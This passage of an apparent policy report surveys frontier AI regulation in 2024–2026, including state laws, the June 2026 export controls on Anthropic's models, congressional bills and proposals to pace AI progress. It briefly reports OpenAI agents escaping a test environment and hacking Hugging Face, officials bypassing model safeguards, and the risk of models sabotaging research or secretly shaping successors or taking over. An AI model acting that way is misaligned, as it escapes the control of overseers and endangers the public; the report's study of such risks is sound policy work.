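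California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, went much further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, and let the state's attorney general sue violators. According to CSIS, the bill placed duties on compute providers and auditors too.

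Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he later signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, so the severity of the bill's duties probably mattered at least as much as the threshold.

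CSIS reports that the shutdown requirement was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

### What the state laws require

SB 53, which Newsom did sign, became the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three with a federal proposal. All of them cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, which in California means more than $500 million a year.

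A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, secures its weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

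Legislators have found outside audits harder to agree on. According to CSIS, California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York did the same with RAISE. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois, however, requires outside audits.

These laws can make a company's promises binding. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model at a certain level of capability, releasing one anyway can break the law. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's 2025 revision, which dropped the limit on releasing risky models, suggests how easily a company could do this.

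None of the three laws lets a state agency block a model. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. CSIS observes more generally that the most burdensome proposals have failed, while those close to companies' existing practices have become law. These laws therefore make existing practices more reliable and visible, but do little to stop a company from developing or releasing a model.

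### The export controls of June 2026

The Trump administration at first opposed such rules and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It changed its position somewhat because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered a government review of models before release, and that the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing models only after "they've been proven safe".

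The executive order of 2 June 2026 was much weaker. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

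Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Kahn (2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, both abroad and inside the United States. The ban applied inside the country under the existing "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic cut off everyone, saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

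Earlier export policy focused on copies of a model's weights rather than access to a service. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a general rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. Older guidance generally did not treat remote use of software on an American server as an export.

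The government's reasons are known only in outline. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards, which is consistent with the bypass that Amazon's researchers discovered.

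A letter dated 26 June let trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to share either model with foreigners in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

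The episode showed that the American government could take a frontier model off the market within hours, without a new law. Export law is well suited to this because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. But the order only restricted access to the model. Anthropic did not have to delete it, reduce its capabilities or stop training its successor.

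### Has the government been approving releases informally?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system without admitting it. The think tank leans left and harshly criticizes President Trump, but its best evidence is a statement from OpenAI.

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had already shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

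There is good evidence that the government held back the release of three models, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. It used a legal order for the first two and made a request for the third, which the developer publicly acknowledged.

There is also good evidence that the government did not state its criteria. It gave a broad reason for restricting Anthropic's models but did not publish the standard they had to meet before it would lift the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean stronger safeguards or something much broader. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the lack of a set process for approving models as the most important lesson of the episode. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order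 had promised, but declined to publish it.

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval. The Center for American Progress infers a threat from the timing, since OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. The inference is reasonable, but there is no public record of an explicit threat. The think tank's more alarming examples, such as a president who gives early access to only one political party, are hypothetical.

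The government might have good reasons to keep some test details secret, because they could show attackers which weaknesses to look for. It could still publish the procedure, the time limits and the level of risk that justifies a delay. Without these, a developer can't know what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competing companies alike. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review.

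### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams by then. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

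The Accord could extend outside audits to the main American developers faster than a law would. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and it gives auditors no legal power to stop a release if they find a serious problem. The June episode may still give companies a strong reason to cooperate, since they know the government has other ways to restrict a model.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

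Several proposals in Congress would replace this informal power with a legal one. One important difference is who has to prove what before a model can be stopped.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the one with the most published detail. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

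| Tier in the July bill | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Give a licensed outside organisation continuous access to assess its precautions |

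The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model in any tier after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

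A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

These rules would have made the Fable order harder to justify. The department would have had to explain in writing how bypassing the safeguards could contribute to deaths or damage on that scale. Anthropic would have replied, as it did at the time, that weaker models could find the same flaws. The July bill also makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still cite another reason, such as trade or foreign policy, and courts would probably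 have to decide whether that was allowed.

This power would reach further than the Commission's power to remove a model from the European market, because it also covers development and internal use. But it is designed for emergencies, so the Secretary could not use it to hold all models below a chosen level of capability unless each one posed an imminent danger.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two weaknesses as an early-warning system. Only the organisations that assess very large developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. The bill would also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as dangerous abilities became possible with less compute.

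Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could release a model unless the government found an imminent danger. Approval in advance is better suited to harms that spread too fast for an emergency order to stop, such as those from an attack tool that anyone can download. But it would also delay harmless models, and a regulator that missed its deadlines or asked for impossible proof could stop releases without ever identifying a danger.

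Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, it would mainly give developers published rules to follow and to rely on in court.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, let the Secretary of Commerce block models that fail federal safety standards, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower bill from Representative Ted Lieu, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

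### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic has publicly supported giving the government some power of this kind. In a June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers.

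According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, this draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

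A court would protect developers better against an arbitrary or political order, and Anthropic has good reason to want that protection after June. Courts can also act within days in an emergency. But judges have little experience evaluating AI models, and the department would have to persuade one before it could act. The wording about harm would make persuading a judge even harder.

Other parts of the draft are also weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would override the main state laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder to block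 a frontier model than it is today.

Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### China

China controls the release of AI services more tightly than the EU or the American states do, but mainly because of concerns about the content they might produce. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

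Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, violence, obscenity and harmful false information. If a model produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, correct the model (for example, through further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

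Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Regulators read this broadly enough to cover general-purpose chatbots. In practice, a company has to complete registration before it launches a service publicly, so registration works much like a licence.

A technical standard from 2024 indicates what the assessment involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content and other risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. To discourage excessive caution, the standard limits refusals to 5% on another set of questions that the model should be able to answer, including some about Chinese politics, history and culture. These thresholds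 apply to behaviour rather than capability, so a model could meet them and still be excellent at finding software flaws.

The *Interim Measures* also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a more capable model and use it for its own research without registering it under the measures. It is less clear how the measures apply to a company that publishes a model's weights but does not run a service. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content, which also has little to do with capability.

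The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse of knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the framework is guidance, and it does not set a maximum level of capability either.

### Does any of this cap general capability?

None of the enacted rules examined here caps general capability. The compute thresholds in the EU and the American states determine which companies have duties, and a company that accepts those duties can train a model of any size. The Commission can remove a dangerous model from the European market, and Chinese regulators can keep a service from the public, but neither power depends on the model exceeding a fixed level of general ability.

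An approval system such as MONITOR's could become a cap if the regulator refused every model above a certain level of capability. The regulator could also approve stronger models as their safeguards improved. Whether the system acted as a cap would depend on the standard for approval and on whether it covered models that companies build for their own use.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Power to block a model |
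|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates the model | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Report training, security and test results | None |
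| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Shutdown ability, safety protocol and audits | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, with enforcement in court |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE, Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties depend on revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents; audits in Illinois | None for state agencies |
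| June 2026 order and September Accord | The company agrees to take part | Early government access; safety teams and outside auditors | None |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires a licence | Keep foreign nationals from using the model | Can end foreign access, which in June ended all access |
| FRONTIER Act (July text, not law) | Above 10^26 FLOP; blocking requires an imminent catastrophic risk | Reports, frameworks and audits, depending on size | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use for up to 90 days at a time |
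| MONITOR Act (not law) | Release of an advanced model | Obtain approval first | No release without approval |
| Anthropic's draft (not law) | The Commerce Department persuades a court that the model is dangerous | Outside evaluation | Only a court can block it |
| China's *Interim Measures* | Generative AI service for the public in mainland China | Control content; for services that could influence opinion, also security assessment and registration | Regulators can keep the service from the public; internal research is exempt |

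## Could the pace of progress be limited as a whole?

A rule that slows every capability does not have to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Supporters call this approach pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them. They accept the drawbacks of a broad restriction to give companies and governments time to repair software, test models and improve safeguards.

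### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The idea gained unusual support on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among those who signed, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

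Two events led up to the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

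*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, gives the letter's full text and a breakdown of the signatures. It was signed by 546 employees of Anthropic, 350 of OpenAI and 199 of Google and its DeepMind lab, about 4% of the three companies' combined staff. The proportion was much higher among well-known researchers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The employees turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, also mentioned antitrust law, which could cause trouble for competitors that agreed to develop products more slowly.

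The letter asks only for preparation for a slowdown. It does not specify how fast is too fast, what evidence would justify acting, or who would decide. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because people could sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is and when to intervene. Nate Soares of MIRI was less pleased, pointing out that "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of test environments or to machines that replace humanity, which call for very different responses. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but a regulator could not enforce anything in it.

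### Four ways to slow down

About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI development, tried to fill in the details. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the American government, from the simplest to the most demanding. The group suggests starting with the simplest and moving to the others as the government becomes able to run them.

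Under a **temporary pause**, the government would forbid companies to improve their frontier models, including models they use only internally. It could do this by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on outside customers' requests. Customers would keep their current models, but no chips would be free for training. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause began, and their human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule under which training can resume.

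**Minimum shares of computing power.** A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5% as it liked. Auditors with employee-level access would check the figures. The company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, it could have a friendly customer do part of its research.

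**A lag before models can assist AI research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. With a nine-month lag, a model completed on 1 January could go on sale that day but could not help build its successor until October. The public would therefore get each model before the company's own researchers could work with it, which reverses the usual order. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape the next model to serve its own aims.

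Under a **ceiling on risk**, outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a maximum. The group prefers this option in the long run. A company could respond by slowing down, choosing a safer design or monitoring its models more closely, and it could move quickly when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

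The group originally advised choosing either the minimum shares or the lag. To enforce minimum shares, auditors have to trace where computing power goes. To enforce a lag, they have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. A programmer who asks a model to fix a slow database query may or may not be helping to train the next model, so the decision could require a lot of judgement, though the group thinks it is feasible with some practice.

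### The compute shares in one company

Suppose a company has a million chips. It uses 400,000 to serve customers and 600,000 to train new models, run experiments and operate AI agents that do research.

| Use | Chips before the rule | Chips under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 250,000 |
| Everything else, including capability research | 600,000 | 50,000 |

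The rule cuts the computing power available for capability research twelvefold. The real reduction would be smaller, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover adds the equivalent of another 5% of the company's chips, which brings the effective total to 100,000 chips and the reduction to sixfold. Progress would not slow by the same factor, since it also depends on people and ideas.

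A limit set as a share of computing power rises as the total grows. If the company tripled its computing power every year, its 5% would be back to 600,000 chips in a little over two years (log(12) / log(3) = 2.3). The government could keep raising the minimum shares to compensate, and the group recommends adjusting them according to measured capability.

The rule would also favour companies with popular products. A company must have 14 chips serving outside customers for every chip it uses freely. A start-up with excellent researchers and few customers would have to leave chips idle or do almost no research, while an established rival could do much more.

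The group's own main reservation is that a constant share provides most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and the models could help with safety research.

A lag has the opposite pattern, holding progress back more as progress gets faster. At the earlier trend for Anthropic's models, 16.4 points a year on the Epoch scale, a nine-month-old model is about 12 points behind the newest one. At the early 2026 rate of 43.6 points a year, it is about 33 points behind, which is well over the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The group hopes this will make a lag acceptable to people who doubt that automated research will speed up progress much, because they should expect the lag to have little effect.

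### How high a risk ceiling would be

The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk ceiling with a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. In its example, there are three frontier companies, and going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. Assessors in the example put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if the companies race. They think good regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

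If three companies each run a 1% risk of disaster every month, the chance of at least one disaster within 17 months is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. But a successful slowdown would lengthen the dangerous period. Over 30 months, a monthly limit of 1% per company would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.6%, so it needs to estimate how long the danger will last before setting one.

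The group admits that even a 1% risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a plane crash does far less harm than the end of civilisation. Nobody knows how to measure a 1% risk of something that has never happened, and two honest assessors could easily differ tenfold. The group would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, which reduces the influence of any one assessor but does not help if they all lack evidence.

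### Why safety research is hard to separate from capability research

A government that required companies to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety would have to decide what counts as safety research. Much research improves both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide training, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into popular products, because a model that follows instructions is more useful. Similarly, a model that learns to spot sabotage in another model's code will probably also catch ordinary bugs.

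Companies know far more about their research than a regulator does, so they could present almost any project as safety work. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that auditors simply check whether the company has published its code and results. A company that did capability research with computing power meant for safety work would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. Outsiders could also spot obvious cases.

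Requiring full publication would discourage companies from running safety experiments on their best production systems, because they would have to reveal how those systems work. They might study older, less relevant systems instead. The group suggests beginning with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability. Companies would publish everything except items approved in advance for withholding, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The government would raise the minimum to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability.

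The incentive seems sound for a company that depends on secret methods to stay ahead, but weaker for one that publishes anyway. DeepSeek, for example, has released detailed descriptions of how it trains its models, so compulsory publication would hardly discourage a company with the same strategy. Any capability research that still passed as safety research would also become available to every developer. The group mentions an alternative in which auditors estimate how much a company would gain from its safety research and adjust the minimum accordingly, but this would require much of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

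### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would turn two of these ideas into law. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and that Becker expects the bill to apply to five companies, which he did not name.

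*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of the bill, and it comes from supporters. They write for the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project. According to the analysis, the bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Other laws also use company and compute triggers like these, which would let the state decide who is covered without measuring capability.

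From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. For a set time after the last change to a frontier model's weights, it also could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to improve its training methods substantially. During this lag, the company could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the lag blank.

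The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027 it could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum for safety research. White adds in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing power. The reports would also include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

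#### The loopholes

Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could gain about a year, though they call this quite optimistic. The most serious loophole they list is that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and better training methods might already make a new small model better than the older, larger ones that the lag permits.

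Epoch AI's estimates suggest this is possible but uncertain. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP should match a nine-month-old model trained with about 5.6 × 10^25. To match one trained with 10^26, the requirement would have to fall about 22-fold a year, faster than Epoch AI's best guess but well within its range. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or changing the exemption.

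The same exemption could reduce the number of companies covered, because only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. Big companies might also let start-ups do research with their newest models. The start-ups would face no lag, their computing power would not count toward the big company's cap, and the big company could end up with the results.

Enforcement is another weak point. Each developer could choose how to count its operations and which chips to assign to which work, so it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the state could not conduct its own audits before then. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage. A company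 with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford $1 million a day.

Lifland and colleagues also worry that the bill would do too little and come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives even odds that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by May 2027, a month after the limits would begin. His colleagues' median dates are later in 2027. Even the April start would be hard to achieve, since California laws take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to pass them as urgent measures.

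Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports mixed views among OpenAI employees. Jason Wolfe supports the bill, while another employee, who writes under the name roon, worries about capping a fraction of compute but likes other provisions. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says that a year earlier the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have put him off. He now thinks there is too little time to wait for a better bill.

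Legislators introduced a separate, stricter package on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that it includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Congress could override these state bills with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

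### A federal speed limit

The SAFE AI Act is a draft bill in Congress that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the bill on 19 November. Two weeks later, Hashim and colleagues described a discussion draft with the same name and the same three sponsors, so it is a later version of the same proposal.

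In their announcement, the sponsors emphasised safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. They did not mention a speed limit, although that power would be the largest departure from existing law. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues, compared with less than four months for the limits in SB 27. A limit on the growth of capabilities would also require reliable measurements of the distances between test scores, which current scales do not provide. California's approach avoids that problem by limiting the inputs to research instead of its results.

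### One company slowing down alone

Anthropic has voluntarily tried pacing on a small scale. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, a much shorter version of the lag described above.

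Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Part of the reason is presumably that other companies carry on as before. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues, so when the training run begins, it can use methods that the company would not have had six weeks earlier.

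The figure comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It still suggests that delaying a training run does little to slow a company if the research behind the run continues. The pause may have benefits the estimate does not include, such as better protection against theft of the new model, or practice for a longer pause.

### MIRI's proposed international agreement

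The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025. The treaty, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would restrict both large training runs and the research that makes small ones more powerful. Lifland and colleagues mention it as one of the lasting arrangements that SB 27 might give governments time to reach.

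The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. The treaty would separately limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, since developers could otherwise keep improving existing large models. People could continue to use current AI applications that are safe.

The main limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the usual American one. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would be just within the limit, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The ban would therefore affect many developers who are far from the frontier, including universities and small companies that adapt or build moderately large models.

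Because training methods keep improving, a limit on training compute would not stay effective for long by itself. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI toward superintelligence, for example by making training more efficient. It also prohibits research that would make compliance harder to verify, such as better ways to spread a training run across many sites.

Restricting research goes much further than limiting chips. A more efficient training method may be a few lines of mathematics, and it may come from work on statistics or ordinary software. Governments have restricted research before, notably on nuclear weapons, but AI research involves far more people and most of it needs no rare materials. MIRI's approach also conflicts with compulsory publication under the AI Futures proposal, which would make some efficiency improvements public as a by-product of safety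 research. MIRI would try to stop anyone from discovering those improvements.

MIRI's researchers believe their proposed agreement would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it at the time. They acknowledge that the political will did not exist and that better methods could make the limits inadequate.

### The Institute for Progress' narrower version

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that promotes scientific and technological progress, takes the letter seriously but finds "pacing" too vague to be a policy. It proposes an if-then rule instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work.

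The company could move them to serving customers and building new applications, or to making models safer and society more resilient. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would go to nearly the same purposes. The main differences are that IFP would wait for evidence of danger, would target particular research activities, and speaks of incentives rather than fixed quotas. IFP would not necessarily object to AI improving much faster than it does today. It is concerned about advances like the one in Mythos Preview's hacking ability happening every week or every day, which would leave no time to build defences.

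In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 steps to prepare. They include requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, giving the federal testing centre CAISI at least $84 million a year, and developing technology to verify how companies use their chips. Most would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

The plan does not set the thresholds itself; IFP proposes that experts do so after careful analysis, and concedes that policymakers may not have long. The AI Futures Project warns that waiting for a milestone can fail because, by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. It would start with a mild form of pacing now, so that officials and auditors gain experience. Its members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown would already be worthwhile. The two organisations therefore agree more about what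 to do next than readers might expect from their language.

### The case against pacing

Slowing AI progress would delay its benefits, which IFP says include economic growth and new cures for diseases. Some of the loss would be permanent, because some people would die before a treatment arrived. Rules that move computing power to customers would reduce the loss by giving hospitals and laboratories more access to existing models, though they would still have to wait for better ones. General models have recently become much more useful in areas such as protein design, so even a year's delay could matter in medicine.

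Limiting the pace of progress is easier to justify if automated research is about to speed it up dramatically, and the evidence for that is mixed. AI clearly does a growing share of the research. IFP cites data showing that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, and a simple forecast by METR that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But if ideas become harder to find or good data runs short, automating these tasks may only keep progress going at its present rate. Models may also keep improving mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, rather than at messier work.

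In August 2026, IFP found conflicting evidence on whether AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic's figures showed its Mythos models rising above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. METR later found that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster, which makes a real acceleration more likely but doesn't establish how much automated research contributed.

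Uncertainty about the pace of progress supports the lag better than it supports a pause or fixed shares, because the lag has its largest effect when progress is fast. The lag would still have a downside for sceptics, because even at the ordinary pace, researchers would have to work with models about 12 points behind the best on the Epoch scale. That is more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

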